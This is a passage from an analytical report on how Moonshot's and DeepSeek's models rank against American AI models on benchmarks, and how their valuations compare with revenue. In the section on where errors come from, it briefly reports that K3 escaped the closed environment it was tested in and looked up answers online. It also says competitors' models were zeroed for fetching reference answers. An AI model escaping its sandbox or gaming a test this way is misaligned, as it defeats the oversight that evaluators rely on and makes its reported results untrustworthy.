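杨 links the wider gap to the larger share of private questions and the greater weight on tasks that models do on their own. Private tests now make up 60% of the index, up from 40% in version 4.2 and 20% in version 4.1. If Chinese labs had been training on the public questions, their scores would fall as the private share grew.

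The results on individual tests give this explanation only limited support. Four tests account for almost all of the 12 points between Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro:

| Test | Opus 5.5 | K3.1 Pro | Weight | Difference in index points | Questions or answers private? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 15% | 3.8 | No |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 10% | 3.1 | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 25.5% | 15% | 3.1 | Yes |
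| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61% | 45% | 10% | 1.6 | Yes |

The two public tests contribute 6.9 points to the new gap, and the two private ones contribute 4.7. K3.1 Pro is much weaker than Opus 5.5 at science and at difficult expert questions, and version 5 gives science more weight. Version 5 also drops three public tests that made up a quarter of version 4.3. Moonshot may have gained from the public questions in those tests, but most of the new gap comes from material that any lab could have studied.

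K3 would have done worse still. Artificial Analysis has published a version 5 total for it only at low effort, where it scored 17. At maximum effort, its results on seven of the nine tests add up to about 21 points, and likely scores on the other two would bring the total to around 30. The newer Kimi model is therefore roughly 16 points ahead of the older one on version 5.

Both October standings are correct for their version of the index. Version 5 is the better guide to how K3.1 Pro compares with the best American models at demanding work, because its tests are harder and labs have had less chance to prepare for them. Investors in the summer saw version 4.1, on which K3 was three points below the top score.

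### What a difference of three points means

The gap between K3 and Fable 5 in July was three points, as was the gap between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 on 23 October. A model that was three percentage points better than another on every test would solve 2 more of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, 3 more of the 100 document tasks in GDP.pdf and about 20 more of the 657 business workflows. On AA-Briefcase it would lead by 60 Elo points, enough to win about 59% of direct comparisons. Few users would notice such a difference in a day's work.

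The same three-point lead could come from a single test, if one model solved 20 more of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks than its rival and matched it on every other test. Someone using the model for programming would notice the difference at once, but it might never show when summarising contracts.

Artificial Analysis shows 95% confidence intervals for the AA-Briefcase ratings, but its announcements of the K3 and version 5 scores give no margin of error for the whole index. The number of tasks allows a rough estimate. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of all the tasks of that kind, then

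standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Opus 5.5 solved 59% of the 70 Terminal-Bench-Science tasks. The formula gives a standard error of 5.9 percentage points, which is 0.9 points on the index at the test's 15% weight. For HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions, the error is only 0.15 points on the index. The combined standard error for all the tests except AA-Briefcase, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared errors, is about 1.5 points. The 95% margin is roughly twice that, or three points either way.

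This margin reflects uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Rerunning the same tasks would probably move the score by less than two points, because Artificial Analysis already averages several runs on most of the small tests. Since any two models are tested on the same tasks, an unusually easy set helps both, and the difference between their scores is somewhat more reliable than the separate margins suggest.

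On version 5, a model with a three-point lead would probably still lead if the same tests were repeated, but a different and equally reasonable set of tasks could erase that lead. Version 4.3 relied less on very small tests, so the equivalent margin was probably nearer two points. Opus 5.5's lead over K3.1 Pro on 23 October was probably just large enough to be real.

Changes in grading can shift scores as much as chance can. On 6 August Artificial Analysis released version 4.1.1, a minor revision that replaced some of the grading models and updated one test. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points as a result.

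Rank is even less stable than the score because the leading models are close together. If K3 had scored 54 in July instead of 57, a difference barely larger than the margin of error, it would have tied with SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, fallen behind Opus 4.8 and lost third place. At the end of September, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had 53 points and GPT-6.1 Sol had 52, so a single point could decide several places. Further down the list, a model can lose three points and keep its rank because no other model is near it.

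### A model's rank and a lab's rank

A lab can have several models near the top of the index. When version 5 came out, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, so Google ranked third among labs with the sixth-ranked model, Gemini 4 Argon.

In July Moonshot ranked third whether one counted models or labs, because the two models ahead of K3 came from different companies. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the best model of each lab that month: Anthropic had 60 points, OpenAI 59, Moonshot 57, SpaceXAI 54, and Z.ai and Meta 51 each. By 4 September Meta and SpaceXAI had also passed Moonshot, leaving it fifth among labs. Google, then seventh, returned to the top three with Argon at the end of September, which probably pushed Moonshot down to sixth.

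K3.1 Pro ranked fourth among models on 23 October, but Moonshot may have ranked higher among labs. K3.1 Pro's 55 points beat the best scores from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was first, and if the two models between them were also Anthropic's, Moonshot was briefly second among labs. On version 5 of the index, Moonshot was fourth among labs at best.

The lab's rank is more useful than its model's rank for a comparison with valuations. Investors in Moonshot buy a share of a company, so it matters little to them whether the competitor ahead has one better model or three. That difference would matter more to a customer choosing a model.

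### How quickly the rankings change

Opus 5.5 led version 5 of the index for one day. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google's new model first with 59 points, one more than Opus 5.5. Google had opened Carbon only to selected users, so most customers could not yet buy it. Carbon led on four of the nine tests, but K3.1 Pro had a higher rating on AA-Briefcase, 1678 against 1609.

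When Euronews and Kitson wrote about Moonshot's valuation in early October, K3 had 44 points, and OpenAI and Google each had a model with 53. K3 was three points behind the leader when it came out, but at least nine behind less than three months later. Newer American models and harder tests both widened the gap. Kitson's claim about K3 matched the index in July but not in October.

Kimi K2.6 had followed the same pattern. It entered the index on 20 April in fourth place with 54 points, three behind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which were tied at 57. Ten days later the gap was six points, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. Each of Moonshot's three main releases since April started three points behind the leader, on the version of the index in use at the time, and soon fell further behind. An article written in the week of a launch will therefore make Moonshot look closer to the American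 labs than one written a month or two later.

The gap on version 5 has changed little since. On 4 December, EconoTimes reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* that K3.1 Pro was about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (those whose weights are not public). By then Artificial Analysis had marked K3 as deprecated, was testing it less often and was advising readers to consider K3.1 Pro instead.

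## Checking the ranking against other tests

Moonshot and DeepSeek look closest to the American labs on benchmarks they chose and ran themselves, and furthest behind on tasks they could not have practised. Estimates of their lag therefore range from just over one month to about ten.

### Tests the developers ran

The score table a lab publishes with a new model usually includes competitors' models. The lab either tests those models itself or copies published scores.

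In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) counted K3's wins on the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's table for the model. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot had said that K3 "substantially outperformed" both Opus 4.8 and Sol. The count supports this for Opus 4.8 but hardly for Sol, because two equally good models would split 35 independent tests 19 to 16, or more unevenly, about three-quarters of the time.

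The count also depends on the mix of tests. Twelve covered images, 12 covered agentic work, eight covered programming and three covered knowledge and reasoning. As scaling01 points out, Moonshot included nothing on cybersecurity, advanced mathematics or very long texts. K3 did badly at cybersecurity and advanced mathematics when outsiders tested it.

For K3.1 Pro in October, Franzen lists these results from Moonshot's comparison:

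| Test | GPT-6 Astra | K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | K3.1 Pro's lead over Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon (long programming jobs) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 46.3 | +5.4 |
| OfficeQA Pro v2 (financial documents) | 54.4 | 64.4 | 62.2 | +2.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam (complex agent tasks) | 41.8 | 43.2 | 42.6 | +0.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 58.2 | 65.7 | 66.4 | −0.7 |
| BenchCAD (3D reconstruction) | 95.9 | 92.7 | 96.2 | −3.5 |
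| Terminal-Bench Science | 68.1 | 38.1 | 63.3 | −25.2 |

Moonshot published its model's weak result in science, where its table shows K3.1 Pro 25 points behind Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis also got a programming score similar to Moonshot's. It measured 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with the 65.7% Moonshot reported, a difference of about one task out of 66.

The competitors' scores are less reliable. Maier (2026) reviewed the footnotes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier, With Its Hacking Skills Deliberately Trimmed*. Moonshot ran its own model at maximum effort, mostly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It took the other scores from public leaderboards, other companies' documents and its own runs. On OfficeQA, it gave zero to competitors' runs that had looked up the reference answers online. Maier thinks the rule is reasonable but notes that it benefits Moonshot's model.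 K3.1 Pro leads Opus 5.5 by only 2.2 points on that test, so a few zeros could determine which of the two ranks higher.

Some of Moonshot's other reported gains are on tests that outsiders cannot repeat. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 61.2% on an internal benchmark of long programming jobs, up from 55.95% for K3.

DeepSeek's launch figures need at least as much caution. Its September benchmarks put V4.1 Flash ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. But Franzen (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that early third-party evidence pointed to good performance for the price, but not to a clear lead in capability. The October update of that model scores 45 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, ten points below K3.1 Pro.

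### Votes by users

Arena ranks models by human preference. A user types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. Arena combines these votes into a rating, and a win over a strong model counts for more than a win over a weak one.

K3 ranked first in July on Arena's board for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that visitors see. According to Axios, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model there, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 tied with Sol and ranked above the standard version of Opus 4.8.

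Votes have a clear advantage over fixed tests because a lab cannot memorise the answers. But people vote on what they can see in a minute or two, so an attractive web page can win even if the code behind it is insecure or hard to maintain. On FrontierCode, where a change must meet the standards of a program's maintainers, even K3.1 Pro, which is better at programming than K3, came far behind Opus 5.5. Arena's voters also choose their own requests, which may not resemble the work that businesses pay for.

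DeepSeek seems to have overtaken K3 on Arena by October. DoNews' *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜首* (2026), an automatically generated news item, reported on 20 October that the latest V4.1 Flash led all open-weight models on the web development and agent boards, and ranked 11th overall. K3's weights were public by then, so K3 must have ranked lower. If the item is correct, Moonshot lost its web development lead over DeepSeek within about three months, while the press was citing K3's success to explain Moonshot's valuation.

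### Cybersecurity rankings

DeepSeek had the other high ranking in the October coverage. On 25 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a Cyber Index that combines three benchmarks of how well AI agents find and fix security flaws. A month later, 박 reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 completed 57% of the tasks and ranked second.

Franzen gives K3.1 Pro 64% on the same index. Either K3.1 Pro was in first place, or 박's ranking left it out and DeepSeek was really third. Moonshot was ahead of DeepSeek either way, but only since 23 October, because its earlier model, K3, had scored 41%. 박 also described DeepSeek's model as the best open one, which was fair at the time because Moonshot did not publish K3.1 Pro's weights until 4 November.

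The ranking may understate the capabilities of some American models. Their developers add safeguards that block many requests related to hacking, and a blocked request can count as a failure. A more capable model can then rank below one that refuses fewer requests.

Scores are also close on a cybersecurity leaderboard from Vals AI, another testing company. V4.1 Flash ranks tenth with 73.69%, and Claude Fable 5.1 ranks 22nd with 70.42%.

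### The hacking material Moonshot removed

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, Reuters, 24 October 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately accepted a lower cybersecurity score for K3.1 Pro amid growing fears that AI could make cyberattacks much easier.

Moonshot noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to Maier, the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage of training. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

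Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its choice on the target. The percentages below come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved | Number of tasks, if the test has 21 |
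|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro with the material left in | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% | 17 |
| K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of that. If it has 21, K3.1 Pro solved two fewer tasks after the removal, which could easily be chance. The drop still changed which lab ranked higher, because only the unreleased version beat DeepSeek's model.

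Constantin notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Moonshot gave a different reason for the removal. It said it did not want open-weight models to push the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier objects that outsiders cannot check the comparison because it relies on Moonshot's internal test. He adds that 81% is still a high score for a model anyone can download.

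### Government and other independent tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April on nine benchmarks from five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). It chose the benchmarks before it saw any results. This matters because the US government competes with China in AI, and choosing them afterwards would have let CAISI pick the outcome.

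The table compares V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put the two models roughly level.

| CAISI's test | Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% | +5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 94% | 96% | +2 |
| FrontierScience | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95% | 96% | +1 |
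| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 46% | 32% | −14 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 60% | 44% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 63% | 46% | −17 |

V4-Pro scores about as well as the other model on the well-known tests but far lower on the last three in the table. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks are not public, and CAISI compiled the hacking test itself. One would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had trained for the public benchmarks, but the table doesn't prove that it did. Both models score above 90% in mathematics, so those tests could hardly show a gap.

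To combine the results, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's ability scale, every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI found V4-Pro similar in ability to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

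CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested K3 in July, a week after its launch. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and gives a model credit for each step it takes from a flaw towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model for hacking. But K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

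The second test was to attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the most capable American models completed 28.5. K3 reached the end in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven.

These differences are too large to be due to chance, but the testers call the assessment preliminary. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to compare what the models can do. A paying customer would get less help from the American models with the same tasks.

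Other testers found K3 stronger at narrower jobs. The security firm Irregular tested a copy of K3 that it ran itself for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 did well on self-contained tasks, including forging certificates and exploiting browsers, and was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack.

K3 was clearly behind in mathematics. The research group Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and scaling01 reported early results in which K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model already seven months old. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) also placed K3 far behind the frontier in mathematics and cybersecurity, though near it on popular benchmarks.

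### How to calculate a lag

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, so many analysts convert them into time:

lag = release date of the Chinese model − date when an American model first reached its score

Like CAISI's scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one estimate of ability. It is a convenient example because Epoch AI (2026) publishes dated scores with error ranges.

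| Model | Release date | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the first American model to reach K2.6's score. It came out 153 days before K2.6, so the lag is five months.

Counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release is the method most favorable to K2.6, because Gemini 3 Pro scored higher. Counting from GPT-5, the highest-scoring American model before Gemini 3 Pro, gives a lag of 256 days, or 8.4 months. If the top American score rose in a straight line between those two releases, it reached K2.6's score of 151.60 in late September 2025, which gives a lag of 6.8 months.

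The error in the score matters even more. Epoch AI's range for K2.6 runs from 148.44 to 159.28. At the bottom of that range, GPT-5 would already have matched K2.6, and the lag would be 8.4 months. At the top, K2.6 would have been the best publicly available model at its release. These extremes somewhat exaggerate the doubt, because the ranges for other models stretch upwards in a similar way, so much of the error probably affects all of them together.

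The lag also depends on the date of measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts from the day a lab publishes the weights, and uses an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. On this index, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November. By 3 December Moonshot had released nothing better, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

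Raschka puts K3 95 days behind American models when its weights came out. If that was 27 July, as Moonshot had planned, American models had reached K3's level around 23 April. K3 was still Moonshot's best model when Kitson's article appeared on 7 October, so Moonshot was then about 167 days, or five and a half months, behind.

### Why the published estimates differ

Most estimates cover open-weight models in general. They are a rough guide to Moonshot and DeepSeek because Chinese labs made nearly all the leading open-weight models in 2026. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates public from private ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, matches models by their Intelligence Index scores.

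Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete. Length here means the time a human would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. In Mozilla's analysis, the best closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and the length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Open models therefore lag by 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or 4.4 months.

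| Source | Scores used | Model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Intelligence Index | K3 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis index for comparisons over time | K3.1 Pro | 2.1 |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis index for comparisons over time | K3 | 3.1 |
| scaling01 | ECI | K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | V4-Pro | 2.2 |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks, some private | V4-Pro | about 8 |
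| Epoch AI | ECI | Best open models, early 2026 | 4 on average |
| Mozilla | METR task lengths | Best open models | 4.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | Open models | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | Open models | 8–10 |

The two estimates of V4-Pro's lag differ by almost six months. On the Intelligence Index it matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was nine weeks old, while on CAISI's tests it was level with GPT-5. The shortest estimate of K3's lag also comes from the Intelligence Index, where it scored between Opus 4.8, released 49 days before it, and Fable 5, released 37 days before it.

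scaling01 considers the Intelligence Index a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of general ability, because more than half its weight in July was on agentic work and short programming jobs. For a company that sells its model to businesses, everyday usefulness may be what matters. On the other hand, a customer's own work is as new to the model as a private test, which is a reason to take the longer lags seriously.

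The choice of index also affects forecasts. In July, scaling01 extended the trends and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027 but never catch up on the ECI. Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese models' average lag had grown slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. An investor who believed the Intelligence Index trend would have a reason to pay more for Moonshot than one who relied on the ECI.

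### Where the errors come from

Training a model on tasks like those in a well-known test can raise its score more than it improves its other work. scaling01 suggests this may be one reason Chinese models have risen so fast on the Intelligence Index, and that another may be that catching up is easier than leading. American labs can prepare for public tests too, so this would distort the comparison only if one country's labs did it more. Because tests become too easy over time, SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of AI into eras and uses the benchmarks that mattered in each.

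Leaked questions and answers are a separate problem because they let a model score well without the skill being tested. Sometimes the answers are in the training data, and a model with internet access can look them up during the test. Constantin reports that K3 did this in August after escaping from the closed environment it was supposed to work in. Moonshot's zeros on OfficeQA show that competitors' models do it too.

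Testers also give models different amounts of time and different tools. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* reports that the model generated 210 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index at its highest setting, against a median of 140 million for comparable models. The extra 70 million cost about $84 at DeepSeek's price, so a low-priced model can be run longer for a better score at little expense. CAISI limited how much each model could write and gave all of them the same basic agent software. It acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of such choices. Stricter limits may lower scores more for models that need many tokens, which could account for part of the eight-month lag.

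Safeguards can lower American models' scores even outside cybersecurity. Moonshot's model card for K3 lists Fable 5 "with fallback", which means a weaker model answers when a safeguard blocks a request. Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis also scored Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol this way. Scoring with fallback is the right way to judge what customers can buy, but it may make Anthropic and OpenAI look less advanced than they are.

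Public rankings leave out unreleased models. Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026, but according to scaling01, its own staff had been able to use a version since 24 February, 42 days earlier. scaling01 estimates the model's ECI score at 161, compared with about 155.5 for K3 three months later, and expected Moonshot to reach 161 around the end of December. If other American models were used internally for about as long before release, counting from the first day of staff access would add over a month to each lag.

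Chinese labs also have unreleased models, so a fair count would have to move their dates back too. Moonshot has at least one, the version of K3.1 Pro that kept the hacking material, that is stronger than its public model in one respect.

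## Comparing the valuations with revenue and with other AI companies

Investors can't directly price a lag of a few months, so they usually compare AI companies by revenue multiple, which is valuation divided by annual recurring revenue. At a multiple of 50, investors pay $50 for every dollar that customers would spend in a year at the current pace. They can't read the multiple as the number of years until they get their money back, because much of the revenue goes on computing power, salaries and training the next model.

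### Moonshot's multiple

Moonshot's valuation rose from $20 billion in May to about $50 billion in October, but its multiple fell by half.

| Valuation | Annual recurring revenue | Multiple | Quality of the revenue figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (May) | $200 million (April) | 100 | Reported |
| $31.5 billion (summer round, pre-money) | $300 million (June) | 105 | Reported |
| About $50 billion (October) | About $1 billion (August) | 50 | Estimated |
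| About $50 billion (October) | $2 billion (end of 2026) | 25 | Company target |

The April and June figures come from Bloomberg, as cited in *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China’s Moonshot AI Prepares for $30 Billion IPO in Hong Kong* (China Money Network, 2026) uses the June figure with a rounded valuation of $30 billion and also gets a multiple of 100. The figures in the last two rows are from Sacra.

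Between May and October the valuation rose two and a half times and revenue rose fivefold, so the multiple halved. That result depends heavily on the August revenue estimate. Moonshot's revenue grew by half between April and June, and for the estimate to be right, it must have more than tripled in the next two months. That is possible, since K3 came out in July at a much higher price than earlier Kimi models. But if the true August figure was $600 million, the multiple was still 83.

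By 29 July Moonshot was already asking investors for a $50 billion valuation, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). That was 167 times the latest revenue figure then in the press, the $300 million from June. At that price, investors would be paying for growth they expected K3 to bring.

Moonshot's revenue had probably risen further by October. It would have to grow about 19% a month to double from $1 billion at the end of August to $2 billion at the end of December. At that rate, revenue would have been about $1.2 billion in early October, and the multiple would have been about 40.

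The $45.2 billion in the ChinaTechNews.com headline is in Singapore dollars. The article gives the valuation as US$35 billion. Dividing the headline figure by June revenue would give a multiple of 151 instead of 117.

### How much DeepSeek earns

DeepSeek's revenue is harder to determine. *报道：DeepSeek开始筹备上市，年度经常性收入达4亿至5亿美元*, an article by 张 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that on 15 July the lab was seeking a valuation of 500 billion yuan ($74 billion) and had annual recurring revenue of $400 million to $500 million. 张 used the upper revenue figure to calculate that the valuation was 148 times revenue. With the lower figure, it is 185 times.

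In September, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reported, citing two unnamed people, that DeepSeek's annualised revenue had reached $1 billion. According to 张 in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*, Liang Wenfeng had given investors the figure himself. Liang was raising money at the time and had a strong incentive to present the most favourable month.

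Actual sales were much lower. DeepSeek took in about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) from January to July, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. That is about $10 million a month.

| Measure of DeepSeek's revenue | Amount per year | Multiple at $74 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Sales from January to July, annualised | $121 million | 611 |
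| July ARR, lower figure | $400 million | 185 |
| July ARR, upper figure | $500 million | 148 |
| September run rate | $1 billion | 74 |

Some of this spread is to be expected in a fast-growing company, but the July figures are hard to reconcile with the sales. An ARR of $500 million is almost $42 million a month, and two months at that rate would exceed DeepSeek's total for the first seven months of the year. Even at $400 million, June and July together would leave only $4 million for the first five months. The July ARR probably reflects a few very good weeks, or includes something that DeepSeek did not book as revenue.

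A price rise in August may explain most of DeepSeek's later revenue growth. The company raised its prices for developers 2.3- to 4.5-fold, and Liang told investors that customers had stayed. If they also used the models as much as before, the new prices alone would have raised the run rate from between $220 million and $435 million to $1 billion. A starting run rate in the lower part of that range would fit the January to July sales better than the July reports do.

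Revenue adds more uncertainty to the multiple than the valuation does. DeepSeek's October round valued the company at about $74 billion before the new investment and $91 billion after it, or 74 to 91 times revenue at a pace of $1 billion a year. Using only booked sales would make the multiple several times higher. DeepSeek's accounts for the last months of 2026 should show by January whether the $1 billion pace lasted.

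### What Anthropic's filing adds

Anthropic is the only leading American lab whose revenue outsiders can check in detail. On 26 October it published its S-1, the registration document a company files before selling shares to the American public. Until then, outsiders had only leaked drafts and investor pitches to rely on.

Anthropic's S-1 reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). An amendment a week later added third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, when it had grown about 144% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second.

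The filing also explains how Anthropic calculates its run rate, the company's equivalent of ARR. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, describes the method:

run rate = 13 × usage fees over the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

The result was about $81 billion on 31 October. Ehsan calculates that it was about $71 billion a month earlier. Anthropic warns that the figure is not a forecast, that nobody outside the company has verified it, and that its growth will slow, perhaps sharply.

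Anthropic's run rate is much closer to its booked revenue than DeepSeek's is. Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $67.8 billion, about 5% below its run rate at the end of September. DeepSeek's September run rate is eight times its annualised sales for the first seven months. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but DeepSeek's figure depends much more on recent growth.

Some of Anthropic's revenue may not last either. The company estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. That share of its first-half revenue is $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion, about as much as Moonshot would earn in a year at its estimated August pace.

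Anthropic's valuation changed even faster than its revenue. Its last private round, in May, valued it at $965 billion. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The next day the price briefly rose above $114, and the company's value peaked at more than $2 trillion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). By mid-afternoon the price had fallen to around $95. In one day, the company's revenue multiple rose from 19 to more than 25 and then fell to about 21, with no new information about revenue.

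The $1.5 trillion appears to be a fully diluted valuation, which includes shares that employees and holders of convertible notes may receive later. Based on Ehsan's figures, the shares already issued were worth about $1.1 trillion at the final price, a multiple of 14. Valuations in private funding rounds normally include the extra shares too, so $1.5 trillion is the better figure to compare with Moonshot's $50 billion.

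### The August comparison on Huxiu

Before the S-1 came out, the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) carried *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), which first appeared on the WeChat account 未尽研究. The article estimated on 23 August that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot together had slightly more than $2 billion of ARR, while OpenAI and Anthropic had more than $100 billion. It concluded that the leading Chinese labs had clearly higher multiples than the two American companies.

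The reported revenue run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI support the American total. Anthropic's was $65 billion at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), and Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's at more than $40 billion in August. Together they come to at least $105 billion, although Fortune warned that the two companies may not calculate run rates the same way.

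The Chinese total was either too low from the start or out of date within weeks. In September, 张 reported that Z.ai had announced an ARR of $1.8 billion and that DeepSeek's was $1 billion. Adding the August estimate of $1 billion for Moonshot brings the total for the three to $3.8 billion. The Huxiu article drew on company disclosures and market rumours, and probably used the earlier figures for Moonshot and DeepSeek. Those add up to about $0.8 billion, which would leave about $1.3 billion for Z.ai.

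The article used valuations of $67 billion for Z.ai, $71 billion for DeepSeek and $50 billion for Moonshot, or $188 billion in all. Z.ai's was a market price, but the other two were what the labs were seeking in funding rounds that had not closed. Using the valuations from their previous rounds, $52 billion for DeepSeek and $35 billion for Moonshot, lowers the total to $154 billion.

| | Combined valuation | Combined ARR | Multiple |
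|---|---|---|---|
| Three Chinese labs, Huxiu's figures | $188 billion | about $2 billion | 94 |
| The same, with prices from completed rounds | $154 billion | about $2 billion | 77 |
| The same, with asking prices and later revenue | $188 billion | $3.8 billion | 49 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $1,817 billion | at least $105 billion | at most 17 |

The conclusion holds after every correction. Even with the later revenue, the Chinese labs' combined multiple is almost three times the American one. But not every Chinese lab has a high multiple. MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong like Z.ai, was worth $15 billion according to the same article. 张 reports that its annualised revenue rose from $150 million in February to $800 million in August, so its multiple was 19, about the same as Anthropic's at its IPO price.

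For a sense of the Chinese market's size, 虎嗅网 also reports that Alibaba, which runs many other developers' models on its cloud, had an ARR of about $7.3 billion from AI products. The article warns that if revenue fails to keep up with spending, high multiples will make it harder for the labs to raise more money. This had not yet stopped Moonshot and DeepSeek, which had both raised new rounds by the end of October.

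### Six companies in autumn 2026

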